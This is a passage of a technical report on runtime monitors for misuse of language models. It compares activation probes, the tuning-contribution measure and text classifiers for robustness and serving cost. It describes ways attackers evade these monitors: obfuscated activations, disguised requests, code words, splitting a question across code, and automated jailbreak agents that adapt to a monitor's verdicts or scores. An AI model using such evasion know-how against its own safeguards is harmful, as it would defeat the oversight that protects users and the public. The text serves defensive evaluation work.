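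| Feedback | The result of each attempt, often only whether the service blocked it |
| White-box | The model's weights, and so its activations for any input. In the hardest version, the monitor's weights too |

A hosted service always faces attackers who get feedback, because users can tell when they are blocked and try again. It faces white-box attackers only if someone has published or stolen the model's weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can compute its activations for any number of inputs. They can also run the model without a monitor, so a runtime monitor protects only the copies whose operators choose to use one. A company that hosts an open-weight model faces both kinds of attack, because attackers can prepare on their own copy before they try the hosted one.

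### Why a fixed readout leaves room

A linear probe compares one number, ⟨w, h⟩ + b, with a threshold, so it places a single condition on an activation with thousands of entries. The probe in the earlier example flagged the activation (3, −1), but it gives (1, −1) a score of 0.27, which is too low to be flagged. If the model's later layers used only the second entry, both activations would produce the same text.

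The Iris Cyber Probe (ICP) reduces each token's activation from 5,120 numbers to 64 features. Changes along the other 5,056 directions can affect those features only through the normalisation step. This leaves many ways to change an activation that the probe doesn't measure directly, but an attacker may not be able to use them. Attackers can influence activations only through the words they choose, and the model must still carry whatever information a harmful answer requires.

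White-box attackers can evade monitors that read a model's internal activations. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks that cut the recall of harmfulness probes from 100% to 0% while still jailbreaking the model 90% of the time.

A monitor that reads more of the network should be harder to evade. *Constitutional Classifiers++* found that a linear probe on all of the model's layers let through about 1.4% of attacks, and that probes on fewer layers did worse. But the test replayed about 7,000 recorded exchanges, so it doesn't show that the extra layers would hinder someone trying to evade the probe.

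### Replayed attacks on Beam

Alfano and colleagues tested ICP on attacks from Shade, an automated agent that Gray Swan built to adapt its attacks to a target. Shade first attacked Beam without ICP, and 8.27% of its attempts succeeded. The researchers then ran ICP on the successful attacks at the 5% setting. ICP flagged about 93% of them by the end of the model's turn, most before the answer began. This left 0.56% of all attempts successful and unflagged.

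The result looks weaker when counted by behaviour, meaning a particular harmful thing that Shade tried to make Beam do. Shade succeeded at least once on 77 of 88 behaviours, and ICP missed at least one success on 16 of those 77. An attacker needs only one unflagged success, and if each attempt had an independent 0.56% chance of producing one, 100 attempts would give a 43% chance of at least one.

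Shade adapted to Beam but never to ICP, because it got no feedback from the probe. ICP's training data also included other sessions from Gray Swan, so Shade's style may have been closer to that data than a new attacker's would be. For both reasons, 0.56% is better read as a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve than as an estimate of it.

### Rewritten attacks on Gemini's probes

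Kramár and colleagues report a case where results on known jailbreaks were misleading about which monitor was stronger. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise each short cyberattack request and used an automated check to confirm that the model's answers were still harmful. The test set contains 431 of these prompts.

| Classifier | Known jailbreaks missed | Disguised requests missed | Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged |
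|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.74% | 20.65% | 19.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro reading the text | 10.64% | 33.87% | 13.11% |
| Attention | 2.40% | 43.39% | 3.28% |
| Rolling attention | 2.41% | 42.46% | 11.48% |
| Rolling attention, scored by its highest tokens | 3.58% | 22.97% | 11.48% |
| Linear, moving average | 2.95% | 14.15% | 75.41% |
| Attention, scored by its highest tokens | 0.8% | 3.94% | 70.49% |

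The rolling attention probe missed far fewer known jailbreaks than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but twice as many of the disguised requests. A developer who ran only the replay test would have picked the probe, which would have been the wrong choice against attackers who disguise their requests.

The activations probably still contained much of the missing information. When Kramár and colleagues kept the trained rolling attention probe but scored each prompt by its highest-scoring tokens instead of by ten-token windows, the probe missed 99 prompts instead of 183, close to Flash's 89. However, it also flagged 12.75% of short harmless cybersecurity requests, up from 6.71%. The two classifiers that missed the fewest disguised requests flagged most harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity, so neither would be usable alone.

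Kramár and colleagues call this set "adaptive red teaming", but each prompt comes from a single rewrite. They first built a more complicated version, in which an attacker model revised its prompts based on whether they had succeeded, and found that it was not significantly better. That is some evidence that feedback helps less than one might expect, at least for that attacker. They also write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

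### People and agents who keep trying

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes four generations of Anthropic's safeguards to keep models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Only the last generation uses a probe. Red-teamers tried to find one strategy that would make the model answer eight target questions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of them at least half as well as an unguarded model would, judged against a rubric.

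| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Cascade of text classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system with a probe. They took 30 hours to find the one vulnerability they discovered, and none of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got the model to answer all eight questions in half the detail an unguarded model would give.

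This is the best result of the four, but the counts are too small to show that the probe made the system more robust. At the rate for the cascade of text classifiers, 198,000 attempts would yield 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, they would yield one or none about 12% of the time. These figures assume that the attempts were independent and equally skilled. They were not, so the real uncertainty is larger. The test does support the claim that adding the probe did not obviously weaken the system, while it reduced the compute needed and kept false refusals low.

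A clean record in such a programme also doesn't mean that no universal jailbreak exists. Red-teamers in the bounty programme found none for the cascade of text classifiers either, but outside experts later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that a fully automated attack succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers using only information about whether its inputs were blocked. More than 3,700 hours of human red-teaming had previously produced one full success.

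Anthropic has since automated this work itself. In October 2026 it met its goal of building a system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. It published results from the system, called Anvil, in November. According to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), Anvil's jailbreaks were more severe than those of human testers in 23 of 24 combinations of biology question and classifier version, and equally severe in the other. Anvil needed one or two days, while people in one bounty round had spent 430 hours over seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for one question out of eight.

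The same results compare replayed attacks with attacks that adapt to feedback. Anthropic repeatedly improved the classifiers that stop users from extracting a model's hidden reasoning. The share of replayed attacks that got past them fell from 31.5% to 0.4%, a nearly eightyfold improvement. When Anvil could adapt, the improvement was about threefold. Before half of its sessions succeeded, it needed 9,003 requests on Claude Opus 5.5, up from 2,631, and 3,764 on Claude Fable 5.1, up from 1,254. In real traffic, successful extraction fell from 18.6% to 8.1% on Claude Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero on Fable 5.1, although Anthropic had improved other protections at the same time.

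These classifiers may read text, activations or both, so the comparison concerns monitors in general. It still suggests caution about ICP's 93%, because a large gain on recorded attacks can be much smaller against an attacker who adapts.

Anvil also has an advantage over most real attackers because it can apparently query a classifier's score and not only its verdict. With a similar budget, Anvil completed 118 of 124 cyber tasks, while an older Anthropic system that lacked score queries and tools for exploring complex strategies completed 75. Anvil also performs better when a stronger Claude model drives it, so a monitor's measured robustness can go out of date even if nobody changes the monitor.

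### Would the tuning contribution be harder to evade?

Tuning contribution (TuCo) measures how much post-training contributes to a response. If a jailbreak works because that contribution is small, there is a good argument that evading a TuCo monitor would also weaken the attack. To raise TuCo, the attacker has to make post-training contribute more, and that may bring back the refusal. If the monitor is a probe, an attacker may be able to change the activations it reads without changing the model's behaviour.

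The argument depends on the extra contribution being the part that produces the refusal. TuCo measures only the contribution's size, and it too sets a single condition on many numbers. The table extends the earlier example of an ordinary and a weakened prompt. P is the summed contribution of pre-training, and F is the summed contribution of post-training.

| Case | Size of P | Size of F | TuCo |
|---|---|---|---|
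| Ordinary prompt | 8 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Weakened prompt | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Weakened, plus post-training activity unrelated to safety | 9.5 | 2.5 | 0.21 |
| Weakened, with base-layer outputs that mostly cancel | 2 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

In the third case, post-training affects something harmless, such as the format of the answer, so TuCo looks normal although the safety-related part is still missing. In the fourth, post-training contributes no more than before, but the base layers' outputs have opposite signs, so their sum shrinks. It is an open question whether an attacker could cause either case with words alone.

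Role-play jailbreaks may not lower TuCo. If so, an attacker who used role-play would pass the monitor even without knowing that it existed.

A company can also keep less of TuCo secret than of a probe. It can withhold a probe's weights, but TuCo's formula is published, so anyone with the model's base and post-trained weights can compute it exactly. Only the threshold is private. This makes little difference for a hosted model with unpublished weights, since the attacker can compute neither measure.

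Nuti and colleagues did not test TuCo against attackers who adapt to it. Their search for attack strings did not try to keep TuCo high, so their AUCs measure detection of attackers who were not trying to hide. In summarising their attacks, Bailey and colleagues name probes and detectors of unusual activations as the defences, and these work differently from TuCo. A fair test would give an automated red-teamer TuCo's verdict after each attempt and measure how often it could get harmful help without being flagged.

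### Combining monitors and retraining them

Probes and text classifiers tend to miss different attacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe and a text classifier agreed less about which jailbreak attempts were most suspicious than two text classifiers did. A monitor that averaged the probe's score with a small text classifier's score let through fewer attacks than either alone, and fewer than one that averaged the scores of the two text classifiers. Kramár and colleagues cite work in which probes defended better than language models against requests written in cipher.

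How much this helps depends on how the service connects the two monitors. Suppose each independently misses 10% of attacks. If the service blocks whatever either one flags, it misses 1%. In a cascade, where the text classifier checks only what the probe flags and the service blocks only what both flag, it misses 19%. Lowering the probe's threshold until the probe misses only 1% reduces the cascade's misses to about 11%. Anthropic's probe is set with a low threshold for this reason, and it sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, around a hundred times what the system finally refuses. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because an attacker with feedback searches for inputs that both monitors miss.

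Disguising a request can also make the answer worse. Two attacks on Anthropic's older classifiers reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. Bailey and colleagues found a similar decline in the database code a model wrote while evading monitors. The decline varies a lot between attacks, so attackers can look for ones that affect the answer less.

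Defenders can generate new attacks quickly and retrain on them. The red-teaming agent that produced much of ICP's training data broke Beam's refusals on half of 100 harmful cyber objectives within 30 queries each. PAIR, an older automated method, needed 131 queries to reach half. After 256 queries, the agent had broken 84% and PAIR 54%. Retraining blocks the attacks that such an agent finds, but the reasoning-extraction results suggest that it mostly makes new attacks slower to find rather than eliminating them. Each retrained probe also needs a new threshold.

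### Secrecy and accounts

Keeping the probe secret helps a hosted service only while its verdicts are secret too. When the service blocks an input immediately, the attacker learns which side of the threshold it fell on. The service could hide this by flagging exchanges silently and reviewing them later, but the harmful answer would already have been sent. Secrecy offers less protection for an open-weight model, because an attacker can train a similar probe on the same activations and practise against it. How well the resulting attacks work on the original probe would depend on how similar the two probes are.

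Finding a weakness takes many attempts, and a service can count them. At ICP's rates on the replayed attacks, an attacker would need about 179 attempts on average to get one successful attack past the probe. Before then, the probe would flag about 14 other successful attacks, in addition to any attempts it flagged that Beam refused. Anvil needed about 2,800 messages per task on the hardest cyber benchmark. Anthropic's safeguards multiplied the number of messages needed by up to 28, which helps much more if someone acts on the account before the attacker has sent them all.

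Anthropic does look beyond single messages. Its safeguards plan for the ASL-3 standard, which covers models that might help people make such weapons, lists offline monitoring, access controls, threat intelligence and rapid response alongside real-time classifiers. The company's *Security* page describes a September 2026 report on whole operations that its threat intelligence team identified and disrupted over eight months.

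Taking action against accounts can also produce false alarms. A security professional could collect 14 flags without doing anything wrong, and a rule based on the count alone would suspend the people who most need the service for defence. Attackers can also split their attempts across several accounts. If they prepare on their own copy of an open-weight model, the provider may see only the final attempt.

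## Cost compared with output classifiers

Running a monitor on every exchange makes every answer more expensive, and nearly all of the extra money is spent on harmless exchanges. Cost therefore strongly affects which monitors a company can run on all its traffic and which it has to keep for suspicious cases.

### Arithmetic per token

A common way to compare monitors is to count their operations, where one addition or one multiplication is one operation. A linear probe needs one of each for every number in an activation. For a probe that reads all L layers of a model with vectors of length d,

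operations per token = 2Ld

*Constitutional Classifiers++* uses Google's Gemma 3 27B as an example and lists it as having 46 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. With these figures, the probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. For a model twice as deep and twice as wide, it would need only about 1.5 million.

A separate text classifier runs each token through its own parameters. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a classifier with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token, plus some for attention to earlier text. A 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many as the probe. Gemma 3 27B itself needs about 54 billion, so the classifier would add about 15% to the model's arithmetic and the probe about 0.0007%.

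The Iris Cyber Probe (ICP) has a more complicated design but requires little more computation. Alfano and colleagues estimate that it uses about 688,000 operations per token. The model it monitors, Beam, uses about 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token, or about 46 billion operations. The test traces average about 41,000 tokens, so ICP can score an average trace with about 28 billion operations, fewer than Beam uses for one token.

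Text monitors use more compute in long agentic sessions if they reread the conversation every time they judge a new step. If a monitor checks a 20,000-token session after every 1,000 tokens, and rereads everything so far each time, it reads 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 20,000 = 210,000 tokens. Caching, which stores the results for text the monitor has already processed, avoids most of this repetition. Alfano and colleagues assume that caching covers 85% of the input, close to the rates they recorded for two of their three classifiers. At that rate, 31,500 tokens in this example would not be covered by the cache.

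Kimi K3, the strongest of the three at finding harmful chunks, uses 104 billion parameters per token. It would need about 6.6 quadrillion operations to read the example session, nearly half a million times as many as ICP. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash uses only 8 billion parameters per token when reading, but it would still need about 37,000 times as many operations as ICP.

Some probes need much more computation than ICP. One design that Alfano and colleagues tested compares every token with all earlier ones, so the number of operations grows with the square of the session's length. At 20,000 tokens it needs about 16 times as many operations as ICP, and it was slightly less accurate on chunks.

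### A second set of weights for TuCo

Computing the tuning contribution (TuCo) requires a full second pass. For a 27-billion-parameter model, this adds 54 billion operations per token, nearly seven times as many as a 4-billion-parameter classifier uses.

A service that wanted TuCo only at the end of the prompt could avoid most of this computation. Nuti and colleagues did not publish such a version, so the following figures are estimates based on how transformers work. In attention, the model computes two vectors for each token, a key and a value, which it uses to find and copy information from that token when processing later ones. To compute what a base layer would output at the last token, the service needs base-model keys and values for every token in the prompt, but it needs to run the rest of the layer only for the last token.

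How much this saves depends on the model's design. In a classic transformer layer, attention uses four matrices of d² numbers each, for the queries, keys, values and output, and the small neural network has another 8d². The key and value matrices account for 2d² of 12d², or a sixth of the arithmetic. In many newer models, several attention heads share the same keys and values. If four heads share each set, the key and value matrices shrink to a quarter of their size and account for 0.5d² of 10.5d², or about 5%.

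For a 27-billion-parameter model, a check at the end of the prompt would therefore take about 2.6 to 9 billion operations per prompt token. The low end is about a third of what the 4-billion-parameter classifier uses, and the high end is slightly more than it uses.

| Monitor | Operations per token | Multiple of the linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on all layers | 377,000 | 1 |
| ICP | 688,000 | 1.8 |
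| TuCo at the end of the prompt (estimate) | 2.6–9 billion, prompt tokens only | 7,000–24,000 |
| Text classifier with 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 21,000 |
| TuCo with a full second pass | 54 billion | 143,000 |

The saving disappears if the service computes TuCo for every generated token, because each one then needs the whole base layer. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 500, a check at the end of the prompt would add about 3–11% to the arithmetic for the exchange, and checking every token of the answer would add about 37–44%. The effect on speed could be greater, because hardware generating text often spends more time reading weights from memory than calculating with them, and TuCo would make it read a second set for every token.

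Both versions of the check need all of the base model's weights in memory. At two bytes per parameter, 27 billion parameters take up 54 gigabytes, compared with 8 gigabytes for the text classifier and less than half a megabyte for the linear probe. Chat services tend to store the keys and values of earlier turns to avoid recomputing them. With TuCo, they would have to store a second set for the base model or process the earlier turns again.

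### Reusing the model's own layers

In 2025, Anthropic studied how far a classifier could share computation with the model it protects. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen the inputs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the cost of running the service by about 25%. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for cheaper ways to detect prompts that sought help with biological weapons. They focused on prompts because most tokens a service processes are input, and because a prompt classifier reads the same text as the model.

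The tests covered several kinds of linear probe. One averaged the activations over the prompt, and another took the highest value of a moving average of the token scores. A third read the activation after an added question asking the model whether the prompt contained harmful biological information. The tests also included a copy of the model's last layer, retrained as a classifier, that shared all the earlier layers with the model.

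The table gives each method's cost as a percentage of the protected model's cost. The last column gives the cost of the separate text classifiers that performed about as well. Several of the costs are illustrative because Anthropic does not publish the size of its models.

| Method | Cost | Cost of comparable text classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average activation | 0.1% | below 0.6% |
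| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | between 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | between 2% and 9% |
| Retrained last layer | 4.25% | 25% |

The moving-average probe and the retrained layer perform best for the compute they use. The moving-average probe did about as well without the added question, using a thirtieth of the compute. The question also delays the monitor's result, because the model has to process extra tokens first.

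Cunningham and colleagues then used these methods as the first stage of a cascade, with a classifier as large as the protected model as the second stage. The average cost of such a cascade is

total cost = c₁ + f · c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of harmless traffic that the first stage sends on. Harmful traffic is too rare to affect the total much. If f is 5% and the second stage costs as much as the model itself, the cascade costs 5.1% with the moving-average probe and 9.25% with the retrained layer, instead of 100%.

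In the experiments, both of these first stages reduced compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy. The retrained layer was generally better, but the probe did better when the whole cascade had to use less than 5% of the model's compute, because it left almost all of that compute for the second stage.

Some cascades were even slightly more accurate than the large classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to the two stages making different mistakes, so that the first removed more of the second's false alarms than of its correct flags. They warn that this may not hold against attackers, who can keep a prompt from reaching the stronger second stage by getting it past the weaker first one.

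### The design of Constitutional Classifiers++

The safeguard Anthropic described in early 2026 is a cascade of this kind. Its predecessor used one classifier to read the prompt and another to read the answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the predecessor added 23.7% to compute.

Classifying the prompt and the answer separately also let some attacks through. Attackers split a harmful question across several functions in a large piece of code, then told the model to put it together and answer it. They also had the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, so that the answer looked harmless without the prompt.

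Anthropic closed these gaps with an exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first, then the answer in batches of tokens as the model generates it, each time using the conversation so far as context. The classifier was a fine-tuned version of Claude 3.5 Haiku and was larger than the previous output classifier, so the new system used 50% more compute than the old one.

To reduce the cost, Anthropic added a smaller exchange classifier as a first stage. It checks all traffic and sends about 10% to the second stage, a classifier based on the newer Claude Haiku 4.5. The first stage costs about a third as much as the second, so the average cost is 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.43 times the cost of running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for about 77% of that total because it runs on all traffic.

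The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe on the activations of the protected model. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the Haiku 4.5 classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores (before the sigmoid):

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

If the probe gives an exchange a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −3, the combined score is 1.10 − 1.35, or −0.25. With a threshold of zero, the exchange would pass. A probe score of 3 would raise the combined score to 0.30 and block the exchange. Keeping the probe's score in the final decision is useful because the probe tends to catch attacks that text classifiers miss.

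The probe would be less suitable as the only monitor, because it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did when each was set to flag 0.1% of ordinary chats.

Anthropic ran the system alongside live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. At the rates it measured, a million exchanges would lead to 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals.

| System | Compute compared with the separate classifiers | Production traffic refused |
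|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of text classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

In Anthropic's headline figure, the final system uses 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier, which uses the most of the four. Compared with the separate classifiers, the saving is about 29-fold.

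Only part of the 40-fold saving in compute comes from the probe. A newer, better-optimised second-stage model cut compute threefold, and adding the small classifier in front roughly halved it. Replacing that classifier with the probe brought a further eightfold reduction. This agrees with the cost formula, in which the average falls from 0.43 to about 0.055 times the second stage's compute because the probe uses almost none.

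An earlier test on recorded exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons suggested that a cascade with a probe could cost 100 times less than running the Haiku 4.5 classifier on every exchange. In production, an escalation rate of 5.5% implies a cost about 18 times lower. The saving depends directly on how much traffic the probe flags, which a test set may not predict well.

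The probe was not the main reason refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the original 2025 system. An updated version of that design, which Anthropic built for the new study, refused only 0.073%, and both systems that relied entirely on exchange classifiers refused less than the final one. The probe greatly reduced the compute the system needs while keeping refusals low.

Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% overhead if applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic. The second stage uses the same amount of compute per token whichever model it protects, so the percentage would be higher for a smaller model.

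### Which cases to send on

Anthropic's cascade escalates the exchanges with the highest scores, while McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, escalated the cases where the probe was least certain. Their probes used one layer of Llama 3.3 70B and were meant to detect conversations in which the model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. The researchers estimate that the probes needed about a million times less computation than language models doing the same task.

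The second stage covered only the k% of conversations closest to the middle when ranked by the probe's score. With k = 20, these are the conversations between the 40th and 60th percentiles. A language model scored them, and their final score was the average of its score and the probe's. For a given amount of compute, this cascade performed better than either monitor alone, even when the language model was weaker than the probe.

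This rule suits their test data, in which half the conversations were high-stakes, so the boundary between the two kinds fell near the middle of the ranking. It would work badly for rare misuse. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, almost all the exchanges in the middle would be ordinary, and the language model would check those instead of the suspicious ones near the top. Escalating the highest-scoring exchanges makes more sense for such traffic.

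A probe's accuracy limits how much compute it can save. In the same test, the best probe found 43% of the high-stakes conversations at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues suggest using probes as a first filter at false-positive rates of 20–40%, where recall is much higher. But a filter that passes on 20% of harmless traffic cannot reduce the second stage's compute by more than a factor of five. Anthropic could save more because its probe worked at an escalation rate of 5.5%.

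A company could also compute TuCo only for exchanges that a probe flags as suspicious. If the probe flagged 5.5% of exchanges and the service reran both the base and post-trained models on those, it would need about 11% more computation than it already uses. That is far less than computing TuCo for every exchange, but still several times Anthropic's total overhead, and the base model would have to stay in memory all the time. Whether this would be worthwhile depends on how much TuCo adds to what the probe already detects, which nobody has measured.

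### From arithmetic to serving costs

Operation counts leave out the time it takes to copy activations, schedule the probe and wait for its scores. Alfano and colleagues measured the total effect by building ICP into SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models. They ran Beam on four NVIDIA B300 graphics processors (GPUs) and simulated 1 to 64 simultaneous users.

ICP either shared one of Beam's four GPUs or had a fifth to itself. The table gives the results for 64 users.

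| Set-up | GPUs | Change in throughput | Change in throughput per GPU | Median time to complete a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam without ICP | 4 | – | – | 3.16 s |
| ICP on a shared GPU | 4 | −4.8% | −4.8% | 3.72 s |
| ICP on its own GPU | 5 | −0.6% | about −20% | 3.50 s |

Running ICP on a shared GPU reduced throughput, the number of tokens the system produces per second, by 4.8%. ICP's arithmetic is about 0.0015% of Beam's, so this loss is more than 3,000 times larger than expected from the operation count. About 0.8 percentage points of the loss may come from a slightly longer measuring period for that set-up. The loss stayed within 8% for every number of users tested.

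Users would probably notice the delay more than the lost throughput. On the shared GPU, the median wait for the first token rose by about a third, from 288 to 385 milliseconds, and the median response took 18% longer to complete. When ICP ran on a separate GPU, the median response still took 11% longer, because each token had to wait for its score.

The fifth GPU almost eliminates the loss of throughput, but five GPUs then produce 99.4% of what four did, so output per GPU falls by about 20%. On these figures, sharing a GPU is much cheaper. A separate GPU would make more sense if it could score tokens for several copies of Beam, since ICP's arithmetic would use little of its capacity, but Alfano and colleagues did not test that.

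These results come from two 20-minute runs of each set-up on one benchmark of agentic work. The benchmark did not include a text monitor, so it does not directly measure how much time or throughput ICP saves compared with one.

A monitor that only flags exchanges for later review, without blocking answers, can avoid most of the delay because the service can send tokens at once and compute the scores afterwards. In a cascade, only the exchanges that the probe escalates wait for the second stage. At Anthropic's escalation rate, that would be about one exchange in eighteen.

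### Labels, updates and access

Running a probe takes little compute, partly because its developers do most of the resource-intensive work beforehand, such as labelling ICP's million training chunks. Some probes need less data than others. Anthropic trained its probe on about a quarter of the available exchanges, and adding more did not improve it.

Labels are also of limited use if the labeled conversations are unlike real traffic. Alfano and colleagues trained one version of ICP on about 325,000 chunks from their automated red teaming, and another on a similar number of chunks, some of them from deployment data and conversations bought from vendors. On deployment and vendor traces, the first version had a partial AUC of 0.698 and the second had 0.836. Synthetic conversations are relatively cheap to produce, but they were not an adequate substitute for real ones here.

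McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on conversations written by GPT-4o, then added real examples of the kinds of conversation used for testing. As few as 32 examples improved the results noticeably. With more, the probes outperformed Llama 3.3 70B prompted to do the same task.

A company that retrains a probe for a new model can usually reuse the labels, because they describe the text, but it has to run the labelled conversations through the new model. For ICP, that means processing 2.1 billion tokens, a step that text classifiers don't need.

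The language models that Alfano and colleagues compared with ICP are given the policy in their prompt, so a company could change what they flag by editing the policy text. ICP and fine-tuned text classifiers such as Anthropic's would need new labels and new training. Covering several kinds of harm with separate probes would add little computation, since even 100 probes of ICP's size would need only about 0.15% as many operations as Beam. Most of the added work would be labeling data for each probe.

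TuCo's main economic advantage over probes is that it avoids this labelling, since a company would need only harmless prompts to set the threshold.

Probes also need software that can extract activations while the model is running. To collect them from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, the interpretability company Goodfire modified an inference server, the program that runs a model for its users. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes adding this function while changing as little of the existing code as possible. According to Alfano and colleagues, Goodfire also reported in October 2026 that it had built cyber monitors for Kimi K3 into a serving system, but did not release that integration openly. Reflection AI's instructions for adding ICP to two common serving programs, SGLang and vLLM, should reduce the work for others.

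Many companies cannot run these methods themselves. A business that builds a product on another company's hosted model normally receives only text, so it can run a text classifier but not a probe, which needs the model's activations. It depends on the provider to run the probe or share the scores. Companies that host an open-weight model can use probes, but they can compute TuCo only if the developer has also released the base version.
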